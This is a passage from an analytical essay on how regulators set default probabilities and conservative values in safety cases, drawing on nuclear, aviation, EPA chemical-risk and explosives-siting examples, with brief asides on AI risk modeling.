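The rule also excludes some events, because the applicant need not analyse the techniques companies use to extract oil or gas after drilling a well. In September 2018, a casing failed in a gas well in the region during pumping, and a mixture of oil, gas and water flowed into a shallow salt formation. Two months later, federal officials found fluid on the surface about a mile away. It had come up through an abandoned potash borehole from the 1970s. The rule appears to exclude accidents of this kind.

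EPA also set another probability in the same calculation, the chance that a borehole through the repository reaches pressurised brine, which could carry waste upwards. The Department of Energy estimated it at 8% in 1996, but EPA required a range from 1% to 60%. The higher values did not significantly change the predicted performance. When the department proposed a new distribution in its 2014 application, EPA rejected it and substituted its own.

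The plant has kept its approval despite the higher drilling rate. Energy Central's *EPA okays DOE expansion of New Mexico nuclear waste project* reports that EPA expected the plant to stay within the 10,000-year release limits.

A historical rate is suitable when the event has a long local record and the applicant could have chosen a different site. When even that record is missing, the regulator can prescribe a single event instead, but then has to consider separately whether the site makes the event more likely.

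### The attacker at a nuclear plant

The NRC's design-basis threat, in section 73.1 of its regulations, describes an attacking force whose members have military skills and are willing to kill or be killed. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The threat also includes land and water vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and other details are secret.

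The operator has to show that its barriers, guards and response plans would stop this force before it could cause a release of radiation. In an event tree, the described attack has a probability of 1 and any stronger attack has a probability of 0. If the secret number of attackers were six, a plant that could defeat six but not seven would comply, and one that could defeat twenty would get no extra credit.

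Publishing the number would show attackers how many people to bring, so only someone with access to the secret details can check whether it is high enough. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat after the attacks of September 2001. It found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after hearing from the industry, which created the appearance that the industry had influenced the threat assessment. Operators cannot submit a low attack probability under this system, but they have the same financial interest in having the NRC assume a weak attacker.

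Critics also objected that the threat does not include an attack from the air. The NRC held that protecting against aircraft is mainly the job of the military and aviation security, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2009. It is reasonable not to ask private guards to stop an airliner, but the exclusion is safe only if another agency actually provides that protection, and the plant's own safety case cannot show this.

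Mock attacks test the plants' claims. Since 2005, federal law has required them at least once every three years. In NRC tests before September 2001, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at close to half of the plants, even though the operators knew about the tests in advance. The attackers' independence also matters. In 2004, the industry hired mock attackers from a company that also supplied the guards at nearly half of the plants.

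A few successful defences are also weak statistical evidence. If a plant defeats the mock attackers in all three of three exercises, the 95% upper bound on its chance of losing is 63%, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. The exercises are better at finding weaknesses than at showing "high assurance". A regulator that specifies an attacker, for a reactor or an AI system, therefore needs to examine how the defence works as well as whether it won.

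### Limits on what a safeguard can claim

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets applicants estimate how reliable a reactor's safety equipment is, but limits how much reliability they can claim. One limit applies to common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event disables several pieces of equipment together. Under ONR's assessment principles, applicants should generally claim no better than one such failure in 100,000 demands. ONR regards this as the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, it may credit only 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

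Suppose one safety channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the applicant installs identical copies of it:

| Identical channels | Failure probability if they are independent | Credit under a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The figures in the middle column assume that the channels fail independently, but a single design error, maintenance mistake or fire could disable all three. Under the limit, an applicant gets no extra credit for the third channel. An applicant who needs a lower figure has to add a safeguard of a different design.

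Software is an extreme case, because identical copies contain identical errors and will all fail on the same input. British and several foreign regulators have agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Having different teams write the software helps, but their versions can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

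Testing offers little support for claims of lower failure probabilities. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to support 1 in 100,000. The tests must also resemble the emergencies in which the software would have to work, and reactors have too few real emergencies for anyone to be sure that they do.

Very small numbers also deserve distrust because the analysis itself may be wrong. Suppose an applicant claims a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis has missed a flaw that would make the system fail 1 time in 100. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the applicant's figure. More detail in the calculation does not help unless it makes a missed flaw less likely.

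An applicant must still justify its own figure when the regulator limits claims. If reviewers start to accept 1 in 10,000 for any software without asking for evidence, the limit has become a lenient default. A limit can also be too strict for a system that is better than the limit allows, and the extra safeguard it encourages brings extra maintenance and new ways to fail. Limiting the claim for each safeguard also doesn't limit the claim for several combined. Multiplying the figures for three safeguards credited with 1 in 10,000 each would give one in a trillion, so the regulator also has to ask what the three have in common.

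The FAA treats software differently. It accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and it lets the applicant follow a development process designed to minimise errors. The more severe the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be. The applicant does not have to defend an unsupportable failure rate for the software, but the probability calculation then includes only hardware failures. It counts programming errors as zero, and protection against them depends entirely on the development process.

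### Pilots who are assumed to succeed

The FAA's treatment of flight crews has the same effect, because the agency treats a crew action as certain to succeed if it passes the specialists' review. The launch rule and the Yucca Mountain rule also avoid estimating an unknown probability, but they do so by setting the probability of the bad event to 1.

At the petrol depot, assuming that the operator always fails gave an estimate of 0.001 overflows a year. If the assumption were that the operator always succeeds, the estimate would be 0 however often the automatic shutoff failed.

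Suppose an aircraft system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and each failure leads to a catastrophe unless the crew responds. If crews fail to respond 1 time in 1,000, a catastrophe happens once in 100 million flight hours, which is ten times the threshold rate. An analysis that assumes crews always respond leaves out this risk.

Requiring an aircraft to survive every omission by its pilots would be unworkable, because pilots have to land it. The FAA instead relies on a review in which the applicant must judge how the crew would respond, verify that the aircraft gives a warning in all the relevant conditions, and consider what happens if the crew does not act correctly. Complex situations may need simulator or flight tests.

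This review is the only protection against an optimistic assumption, and reviewers can only accept or reject the assumption. They might find it reasonable to expect an action that crews perform correctly 999 times in 1,000, and also one they perform correctly 95 times in 100. The calculation would treat both as certain. The FAA also lets the applicant assume during the review that the warning system is working, apart from the failures it is reporting.

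Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how such a review can fail. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter this movement, and so had not classified it as catastrophic. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the other alarms that the same sensor fault would set off, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than the crews did in the air.

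Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond to them. Under that guidance, the FAA still assumes that an accepted pilot action will succeed. A regulator that assumes this can also ask for the calculation to be repeated as if the crew did nothing, which would show which actions prevent a catastrophe on their own. Those are the actions to test in a simulator, with every alarm the real fault would produce.

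## Combining fixed values with the applicant's estimates

A safety case often multiplies different kinds of numbers. For a petrol depot, it might multiply the regulator's cautious default for the probability of operator error by the company's best estimate for the probability of shutoff failure. Each number can be reasonable on its own while the product is far too high or too low.

### How caution compounds

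Multiplying several high percentiles gives an even higher percentile of the product, because independent factors are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges at once. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety".

The effect is easy to calculate for lognormal factors. The logarithm of a lognormal factor follows a bell curve, so the factor is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

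95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

Now multiply n independent factors of equal spread. Their logarithms add up, so the product of the 95th percentiles lies 1.645nσ above the median on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the sum is only σ√n, because high and low values partly cancel. The number of standard deviations above the median is therefore

1.645nσ ÷ σ√n = 1.645√n

For three factors this is 2.85, about the 99.8th percentile of the product. For five it is 3.68, about the 99.99th. The percentile doesn't depend on how well the factors are known, because σ cancels.

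The size of the overstatement depends on σ. If each of three 95th percentiles is ten times its median, their product is 1,000 times the median product, while the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times the median. If each is twice its median, the figures are 8 and 3.3. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of compounding, the percentile and this kind of ratio, and reports that compounding is dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. Compounding is weaker when one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty. If one 95th percentile is ten times its median and the other two are 1.26 times theirs, the product of the three is at about the 97.5th percentile.

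A regulator who wants the 95th percentile of the result could publish the 83rd percentile of each factor if there are three equally uncertain factors, or the 77th percentile if there are five. But the regulator would need to know how many uncertain factors each applicant's calculation will contain.

Compounding conservative assumptions has practical drawbacks. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, describes a site that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When staff tested the interlock by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. Another operator's worst-case doses were around 200 times its best estimates. When the figures were reviewed, even the best estimates proved cautious enough to serve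 as the conservative figures.

### When a cautious value is too low

A threshold usually limits expected harm, such as the average number of overflows per year, so the matching value for an uncertain factor is its mean. The 95th percentile can be lower than the mean, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases are.

Suppose the depot's owner is 97% sure that the shutoff fails 1 time in 1,000, but sees a 3% chance that an installer wired it wrongly and it never works. The 95th percentile of the failure probability is 1 in 1,000, but the mean is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.031, which is about 31 times higher.

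The same can happen with a lognormal factor, whose mean is the median × e^(σ²/2). The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when

σ²/2 > 1.645σ, so σ > 3.29

When a lognormal factor has σ = 3.29, its mean and its 95th percentile are both e^(1.645 × 3.29), or about 224, times the median. If σ is larger, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, so a regulator who publishes the 95th percentile as a cautious value understates the expected risk. Uncertainty this wide is possible, since the ASSURANCE teams' first estimates for the truck's unloading arm differed by a factor of 25,000.

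A lognormal curve for a probability includes impossible values above 1, because the curve has no upper limit. Baker and Tatom's *Uncertainty Modeling Enhancement Concepts in Quantitative Risk Assessment Methodology* lists this as a weakness of the US military's method for assessing explosives sites. Counting every value above 1 as 1 can bring the mean below the 95th percentile. For a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 0.224, this cap gives a mean of about 0.044, a fifth of the 95th percentile. For a median of one in a million and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000, it reduces the mean from 0.0068 to 0.0017, which is still above the 95th percentile. The cap doesn't apply to frequencies, such as attacks per year, because they can exceed 1.

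A calculation can be open to both errors. Take six independent frequencies or multipliers, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median:

| Method | Result, as a multiple of the median product |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six 95th percentiles | 1,000,000 |
| Multiply the six means | 357 |
| Find the 95th percentile of the product | 281 |

The middle row gives the expected value exactly, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, recommends the mean because it moves towards higher percentiles as uncertainty grows, and so includes some caution where it is most needed.

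The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the rare, extreme values that people know least about. If the chance of faulty wiring is 1% instead of 3%, the shutoff's mean failure probability drops from 0.031 to 0.011. As Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya note in *Whereof one cannot speak*, critics of probabilistic risk assessment often object that the distributions it needs are not available. A regulator who publishes a mean should therefore also publish the assumptions about extreme values used to calculate it.

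### Factors that rise together

Multiplying means is correct only if the factors are independent. At the depot, understaffing could cause both overrun deliveries and missed alarms. Suppose one night in ten is understaffed, and operators miss 1 alarm in 10 on those nights and none on the others. Drills spread evenly over the year would show a failure rate of 1 in 100, the owner's figure. But if overruns are five times as common on understaffed nights, about 36% of them happen on those nights, and operators miss 3.6% of the alarms for real overruns:

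0.1 × 0.036 × 0.01 = 0.000036 per year

This is above the threshold of 0.00002, although both of the averages in the original calculation were correct.

Uncertainties can also be linked, for example when two defaults both depend on how well a typical site trains its staff. For two lognormal factors with tenfold margins and a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, multiplying the means understates the expected result by a factor of 2.7, and for three such factors by a factor of nearly 20. Positive correlation also reduces compounding. If three factors always rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product. The 99.8th percentile figure for three factors therefore applies only if they are independent.

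A regulator that knows about the understaffing can set the operator's default to the probability of missing an alarm during a real overrun. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that some simpler models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or weakly correlated. It describes an alternative, Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each stage can depend on earlier ones. These networks need more numbers, since a step that depends on three earlier yes-or-no conditions has eight probabilities instead of one. The paper says that getting well-calibrated figures from experts is also difficult.

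### When history fixes only the product

Records sometimes show how many attacks succeeded but not how many were attempted. Suppose saboteurs succeeded at one type of site twice in 20 years, or 0.1 times a year. The number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds must then equal 0.1. If the regulator sets a default of 10 attempts a year, the fitted chance of success is 1 in 100. If it chooses 100 attempts a year to be cautious, the fitted chance falls to 1 in 1,000.

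Whether the higher default raises or lowers the final risk depends on what the applicant does with the two numbers next. These are invented examples:

| Change to the calculation | Successes per year, default of 10 attempts | Successes per year, default of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A new tool triples the chance of success | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The tool adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success | 0.2 | 1.1 |
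| The tool brings 20 extra attempts, with the old chance of success | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The tool triples the chance of success, and the applicant substitutes its own figure of 10 attempts | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The high default is harmless when the calculation only scales the historical product, and it is cautious when the tool adds a fixed amount to every attempt. It lowers the result when the calculation applies the fitted chance of success to a different number of attempts. In the last row, the applicant corrects the number of attempts, which was too high, but obtains a risk ten times too low because the chance of success still reflects 100 attempts. A conditional assessment that assumes one attack also understates the risk, since it uses only the chance of success.

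A regulator should therefore publish values that were fitted together as a pair, and require an applicant who replaces one to refit the other. It can also run the calculation with both a high and a low number of attempts, because neither number is cautious for every use.

### Distorted rankings and hidden margins

Safety cases also help owners decide what to fix first, and defaults that add caution to only some risks can mislead them. Suppose the depot's best estimates are 0.00001 overflows a year and 0.00003 serious leaks a year from a pipe. If the regulator's default raises the operator's failure probability tenfold and no default applies to the pipe, the calculated overflow rate rises to 0.0001 a year, while the leak rate stays at 0.00003. If the owner could afford to reduce only one of these risks, and could cut either by 90%, these figures would favour the tank. On the best estimates,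 repairing the pipe would prevent three times as many accidents.

The Safety Directors Forum gives the same warning about mixing conservative and best-estimate values in probabilistic analysis. It adds that an overly conservative accident analysis can lead to so much inspection and maintenance that workers receive significant radiation doses and the overall risk rises.

People who use the result often cannot see how much caution it contains. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) complain in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions* that EPA multiplied conservative choices together without telling officials or the public how far the result might overstate the risk. Barnard and Morgan worked at a law firm, and McClellan, who had also opposed Finkel's plausible conservatism, was a former president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology. But the complaint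 does not depend on wanting less caution. The National Academies committee of 1994 also warned that managers might be "operating in the dark" if nobody calculated the uncertainty. Officials who want a large margin still need to know whether they have one, and calculating the uncertainty may show that the supposed margin is negative.

### Setting defaults and the threshold together

If the defaults make every depot look 20 times as dangerous as it is, a regulator that sets a threshold of 0.00002 overflows a year will reject any depot whose true risk is above 0.000001 a year. The regulator may want that stricter limit, but should choose it deliberately.

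For Superfund, its programme for cleaning up contaminated land, EPA set a goal for the cancer risk remaining after a clean-up and decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that EPA's guidance then prescribed conservative assumptions that compounded, so that companies had to clean up far more than EPA's own criteria required.

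The US military's method for siting explosives could accidentally loosen safety requirements. The method, described by Conway, Tatom and colleagues (2026) in *Updates to Uncertainty Model within the DoW Risk-Based Explosives Siting Methodology*, multiplies factors such as the chance of an explosion, the chance that it kills someone nearby and the number of people present. It treats each point estimate as a median and adjusts for uncertainty and correlation to find the expected number of deaths. Among other limits, the annual risk of death to any one person unconnected with the work must be below one in a million. The military compared its limits with the results for more than 60,000 combinations of explosives and buildings. Most arrangements that met the older rules on safe distances also passed the new test, but a non-trivial number failed, mostly those involving riskier operations.

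The military is considering treating the point estimates as means rather than medians. Baker and Tatom found that this cut the expected deaths by between 41% and 94% in four test cases. A 94% cut has the same effect on the verdict as making the threshold about 16 times looser. The change may be right, since some of the scientists who built the models never meant their estimates as medians. But the comparison with 60,000 cases used medians, so the military would need to repeat it before relying on the old limits.

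Conway and colleagues point out that uncertainty would then no longer affect the verdict, and suggest a further check at the 95% level. The limit for that check would need to be chosen carefully, because the 95th percentile of a lognormal risk is never more than about 3.9 times its mean. A second limit ten times the first would therefore reject nothing that had passed the first. The 95th percentile cannot be a hundred times the mean, as Conway and colleagues suggest it could be, because a risk cannot be negative and a 5% chance of a value that high would alone contribute five times the mean.

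A regulator can test its proposed defaults and threshold in a similar way before publishing them, by running the calculation on several designs that it would clearly approve or refuse. If the verdicts are wrong, it can adjust the defaults or the threshold. No single threshold can correct for compounding if one design relies on two cautious defaults and another on five, so it is safer to use means for most factors and limit the number of cautious values.

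The Safety Directors Forum recommends roughly this approach for calculating the consequences of nuclear accidents, with typically two factors set near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. For five equally uncertain lognormal factors, the result is at about the 96th percentile of the product if each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median, and at about the 99th if it is ten times its median. The rule therefore limits the compounding of conservatism well when uncertainties are modest, but less well when they are large.

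The applicant should also report a best-estimate result beside the regulatory one, as the Forum advises for nuclear safety cases. A sensitivity test on each default in turn then shows which of them decide the verdict. Suppose the depot's regulator sets 0.15 overruns a year and an operator failure probability of 1 in 10, while the owner's records support 1 in 100 for the shutoff:

| Values used | Overflows per year | Verdict at 0.00002 |
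|---|---|---|
| Both defaults | 0.00015 | Refuse |
| Best estimate for overruns (0.1) | 0.0001 | Refuse |
| Best estimate for the operator (1 in 100) | 0.000015 | Approve |
| Both best estimates | 0.00001 | Approve |

If the best estimates are right, the overstatement is fifteenfold, and the refusal depends on the operator's figure. The owner knows that better evidence on overruns would not win approval, and the regulator knows which of its defaults it may have to defend. In a longer calculation, the applicant should also replace defaults in pairs, because two defaults can together determine the verdict even when neither does alone.

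## Writing the rule for departures

The depot in the last example fails because of one number, the default of 1 in 10 for its operator. The owner thinks 1 in 100 is more accurate, but can use it only if the regulator's rule for departures allows it. In that rule, the regulator has to specify who carries the burden of proof, how much evidence is enough, who reviews it, and whether later applicants can rely on a figure the regulator has accepted.

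### How much evidence is enough

A default normally puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace it, but still allows them to argue against it. According to Barnard and colleagues, EPA's lawyers tried to prevent such argument in the 1970s. They asked the officer hearing a pesticide case to accept a set of "principles" about cancer, taken from an earlier hearing, as facts that needed no further proof. The officer refused. EPA put the same idea into its guidelines, where it developed into default assumptions that companies could challenge.

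The FAA lets a manufacturer replace a published probability if the new figure is based on statistically valid data or service experience. The manufacturer has to justify the data and should get the agency's agreement early. Late in the project, rejecting the figure might force the manufacturer to redesign the aircraft, so the agency's staff would be under pressure to accept weak evidence.

The FAA's rule sets no sample size or confidence level for "statistically valid", and the choice affects how much evidence an applicant needs. If the depot's regulator credits only the 95% upper bound on the operators' failure rate, about 300 clean drills are needed to support a figure of 1 in 100. The owner does not need a figure that low. With the regulator's figure of 0.15 overruns a year, the depot passes if operators fail no more than 1 time in 75, which about 225 clean drills would support. A rule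 that credits the upper bound lets the owner decide how much evidence to collect.

Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that cannot validate a critical figure can instead show that its conclusion holds across the figure's whole range of uncertainty. Reviewers also need to check what else a new figure would change. The FAA generally does not accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic in combination with some flight condition, but it makes an exception for conditions that are "extremely remote", on the order of one in 10 million per flight hour or less. Of its two published figures for a stall, the older one (1 in 100,000 per flight) is well above that limit and the newer one (3 in 100 million per flight hour) is below it. A manufacturer that switched to the newer figure could therefore argue that it no longer had to consider a single failure during a stall.

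Data of this kind can correct a default that is a measurable quantity, but not one that rests on a theory. Wilson lists several defaults that a survey could check, such as a body weight of 70 kilograms, water consumption of two litres a day and an average stay of three years in a rented apartment. A survey could not settle whether EPA is right to assume that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses.

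In its 1986 guidelines, EPA asked for "adequate evidence" to depart from that assumption. The 1994 National Academies committee found that EPA had never clearly explained what this meant. In practice, EPA seemed to wait until knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified a departure. One company would find it hard to buy a consensus, but consensus forms slowly, and a few determined dissenters can block it. The committee wanted criteria that were more precise but not so rigid that defaults became fixed rules. Its members could not agree on the wording. In their paper for the National Academies, McClellan and North opposed any sharp line between plausible and implausible theories, because scientists would disagree about which side a theory fell on.

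### Reviewers and later applicants

EPA relied on outside scientists, mainly its Science Advisory Board, to review proposed departures. The board's decisions, as the National Academies committee describes them, show that it could tell a promising theory from an established one.

Several chemicals, and unleaded gasoline, cause kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or other species. Researchers traced the tumours to a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and that nobody has detected in people. In 1991 EPA published criteria for deciding whether a chemical causes tumours through this protein. If a chemical meets all of them, EPA no longer counts these tumours as evidence of a risk to humans, but it still considers whether the chemical might cause cancer in another way.

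The board endorsed that policy but rejected a similar argument about the solvent trichloroethylene. The solvent causes liver tumours in mice, possibly through a process that human liver cells are much less sensitive to. The board called this explanation "plausible but unproven" and encouraged more research.

A departure for a whole class of chemicals saves each company from proving the same mechanism again, but any mistake in it applies to every chemical in the class. Some researchers thought the rat protein might only carry toxic substances to the kidney. If so, other proteins might do the same in people, and EPA would have been wrong to dismiss the tumours for the whole class. A regulator that accepts a general departure should therefore say what evidence would make it reconsider.

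An estimate that replaces a default also needs its own margin for error. EPA cut its risk estimate for methylene chloride, another solvent, about ninefold after researchers modelled how mice and people break it down. Later papers pointed out that neither EPA nor the original researchers had considered the uncertainty in the model's parameters. According to one of them, EPA should have raised its estimate instead if it wanted to be cautious.

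Whether a departure should carry over to later cases depends on the factor. If an applicant proves that a storm is rarer than the regulator thought, the default is wrong for everyone and the regulator should change it. But evidence that one depot's operators are reliable doesn't show that another depot's are. Equipment falls in between. A manufacturer can cite the service record of a similar aircraft system, but the FAA expects it to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies. For the most serious failures of complex systems, the manufacturer typically needs all the design data for the older system, which a competitor is unlikely to share.

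Sharing accepted evidence also reduces the reward for producing it. US pesticide law therefore gives a company a period of exclusive use of its studies, then requires competitors who rely on them to pay compensation.

### EPA puts the data first

Under the guidelines announced in EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), the agency's scientists first critically analyze the available information and use a default only if they need one to deal with uncertainty or missing data. Previously, EPA often used its defaults unless it had sufficient reason to depart from them.

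In its response to public comments, EPA wrote that the change removed the need to answer requests for departure criteria. This is unconvincing, because someone still has to decide when the data are good enough to do without a default. EPA's guidelines keep the straight-line assumption wherever the agency lacks "sufficient information" about how a chemical causes cancer. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the default still applies. The new order probably most affects how hard EPA's scientists look at the data before they fall back on the default.

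Some commenters on the change wanted to keep the defaults because they protect health, while others wanted EPA to avoid them as far as possible. Some also feared that the standard for replacing the straight line had become impossible to meet. EPA replied that it could not foresee every combination of studies, but it promised to publish real examples online, which would at least show companies what had worked.

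The guidelines also let EPA present results from more than one approach when each has significant biological support and scientists have not settled on one. This helps an official who is weighing several considerations. For a safety case, though, the regulator would have to say in advance which result it will compare with the threshold. Otherwise an applicant whose evidence falls short of the standard could still argue for approval on the lower result. The guidelines bind neither EPA nor the companies it regulates, so a company that meets them cannot be sure that EPA will follow them.

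### Chloroform in court

Chloroform forms when suppliers disinfect drinking water with chlorine. US law requires EPA to set a health goal for such a contaminant, at a level with no known or expected harm, and a separate enforceable limit that can take cost into account. For substances that probably cause cancer, EPA assumed that no dose was harmless, so it set the goal at zero. In March 1998 it announced that chloroform seemed to be harmless below a threshold and suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. In December its final rule set the goal at zero, saying that EPA wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board and others before adopting a different goal.

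An industry group sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000) a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal. The Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science, which the court took to mean the science available when EPA issued the rule. EPA could consult its board and change its conclusions later, but it could not act against its own scientific findings in the meantime.

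The ruling depended on the wording of one statute and on EPA's having already accepted the evidence for a threshold, so it does not forbid cautious defaults. If EPA had found the evidence inadequate, the case would have been much harder to decide. A regulator under a similar law should therefore finish its review before it announces a conclusion. If it wants a margin of safety that remains when the evidence improves, it should put the margin in the acceptance threshold, where it does not depend on a disputed scientific claim.

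Winning this departure also did not settle the number. EPA had calculated its goal from a safe daily dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, using the standard figures for weight and water consumption. It assumed that drinking water could account for 80% of the safe dose:

0.01 × 70 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 0.28 milligrams per litre, or about 300 parts per billion

In 2006, EPA set a new goal of 70 parts per billion by allotting drinking water only 20% of the allowable dose. Once the straight-line default no longer applied, the assumed share from drinking water changed the goal by a factor of four.

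### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the cooling water escapes and emergency pumps have to replace it before the fuel overheats. US rules of 1974 require applicants to calculate how hot the fuel's metal cladding would get, and the result must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Under Appendix K to the rules, applicants had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay produced 20% more heat than the industry standard of the time predicted. They also had to ignore some of the cooling that might occur early in the accident. They could not replace these values with their own estimates, however good their evidence.

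Research then showed how cautious the method was. At a small test reactor in Idaho, experimenters drained the cooling water in 1978 and 1979. Water reached the fuel again within seconds, and the cladding stayed hundreds of degrees below the limit. The United States, Germany and Japan ran large tests of how water refills a core, and researchers used the results to check computer models of the whole accident. Other scientists measured decay heat more accurately, which made the 20% margin hard to justify.

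In 1988 the NRC allowed applicants to use a realistic model instead of Appendix K if they compared the model with experiments, calculated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC guidance accepted 95% as high enough. Applicants who chose a realistic model could no longer rely on the prescribed margins, so they had to find and quantify their models' errors themselves.

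Many applicants came to do this by running the model with inputs drawn at random. If 59 runs are independent, the chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The applicant can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest of the 59 results is at or above the 95th percentile. If that result is below 2,200°F, the reactor passes. The confidence applies only to uncertainties that the model includes.

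Lower calculated temperatures were worth money to the operators, who could then run parts of the core at higher power, arrange the fuel more efficiently, or keep operating with more steam generator tubes plugged. The gains came slowly. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, got approval for its realistic method for large pipe breaks only in 1996. Governments had also paid for much of the research, so the case is weak evidence that a strict rule makes companies produce data.

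In 2000, the NRC made a smaller change that tested that idea more simply. The 102% assumption allowed for a 2% error in measuring the reactor's power. The NRC let operators use a smaller allowance if they could show that their instruments were more accurate. An operator whose new flow meter reduced the error to 0.4% could apply to raise its power by 1.6%, or 16 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt plant, and many operators bought the meters.

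Replacing one cautious value can be dangerous when the rest of the method has gaps. In 2002 NRC researchers examined whether applicants could keep Appendix K but use a newer, lower figure for decay heat. They warned that the margin in the old figure might be covering effects the method did not model well, such as emergency cooling water boiling on its way down to the core. Applicants who take the second route, introduced in 1988, have to account for such effects, but those who replaced only the decay heat figure would lose the margin without fixing the gaps. The regulator therefore needs to know which defaults make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the method, and to require applicants who replace those defaults to fix the weaknesses at the same time.

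### Defaults that draw out information

The economic theory behind these incentives comes from contract law. When a contract leaves something out, a court usually fills the gap with a term that most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that the law should sometimes use a "penalty default" instead. This is a term that the better-informed party would not want, which gives that party a reason to speak up and replace it.

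Their best-known example is an English case of 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a customer who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier and can then negotiate special terms. If the carrier always had to pay, such a customer could stay silent and let other customers share the cost.

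In a safety case, the applicant usually has the relevant information. Suppose depot operators' true failure probabilities range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5, and each owner knows its own figure and can prove it cheaply. If the default is 1 in 5, every owner with a lower figure has a reason to disclose it, at least if it could affect approval. If the default is 1 in 20, an owner whose operators fail 1 time in 5 keeps quiet and is assigned a quarter of its true figure. To prevent this, the default must be at least as high as the worst applicant's true figure.

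The theory works less well when proof is expensive. If 225 drills cost more than a better shutoff, the owner will buy the shutoff and the regulator will learn nothing about the operators. That may benefit the depot's neighbours, but it would be a poor outcome if the shutoff were unnecessary. Industries backed the kidney tumour research, and the National Academies committee attributes the extensive studies to the economic importance of gasoline and several of the chemicals. By contrast, EPA had not revised its assessment of cadmium since 1985, although EPA and its advisers agreed that different cadmium compounds probably carried different risks.

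A penalty default also achieves little when nobody can obtain the information. No applicant can run enough trials to prove a failure probability of one in a billion, so a harsh default for such a factor only makes the threshold stricter. An owner may also prefer to accept the default rather than record missed alarms, because the records might attract an inspection or help a neighbour win a lawsuit.

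Ayres and Gertner's argument is about a party that knows the truth and decides whether to reveal it. An applicant for approval often has only an uncertain estimate, and it can see that estimate before deciding whether to submit it.

### When only the low estimates arrive

Suppose a factor has a true value of 0.1 for every applicant. Each applicant commissions a study, which is equally likely to be three times too high (0.3) or three times too low (0.033). Applicants submit only estimates that are lower than the default. With a default of 0.1, half the applications use 0.1 and half use 0.033:

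(0.1 + 0.033) ÷ 2 = 0.067

The average value in use is a third too low, even though the default was exactly right and no study was biased. With a default of 0.3, the average is (0.3 + 0.033) ÷ 2, or 0.167. A default of 0.167 would bring the average to 0.1.

Raising the default to correct the average estimate does not correct the regulator's decisions. Suppose an application passes only if this factor is 0.06 or less, and the true value is higher than that for every applicant, so the regulator should refuse them all. Half the applicants have a study that gives 0.033, and they pass whether the default is 0.1 or 0.3. The other half use the default and fail at either value, so raising it only makes their applications look worse.

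The problem grows if applicants can repeat the study. With three independent studies, the chance that at least one comes out low is 7 in 8.

| Rule and behaviour | Average value, default 0.1 | Average value, default 0.3 | Share wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, submitted only if it lowers the value | 0.067 | 0.167 | 1 in 2 |
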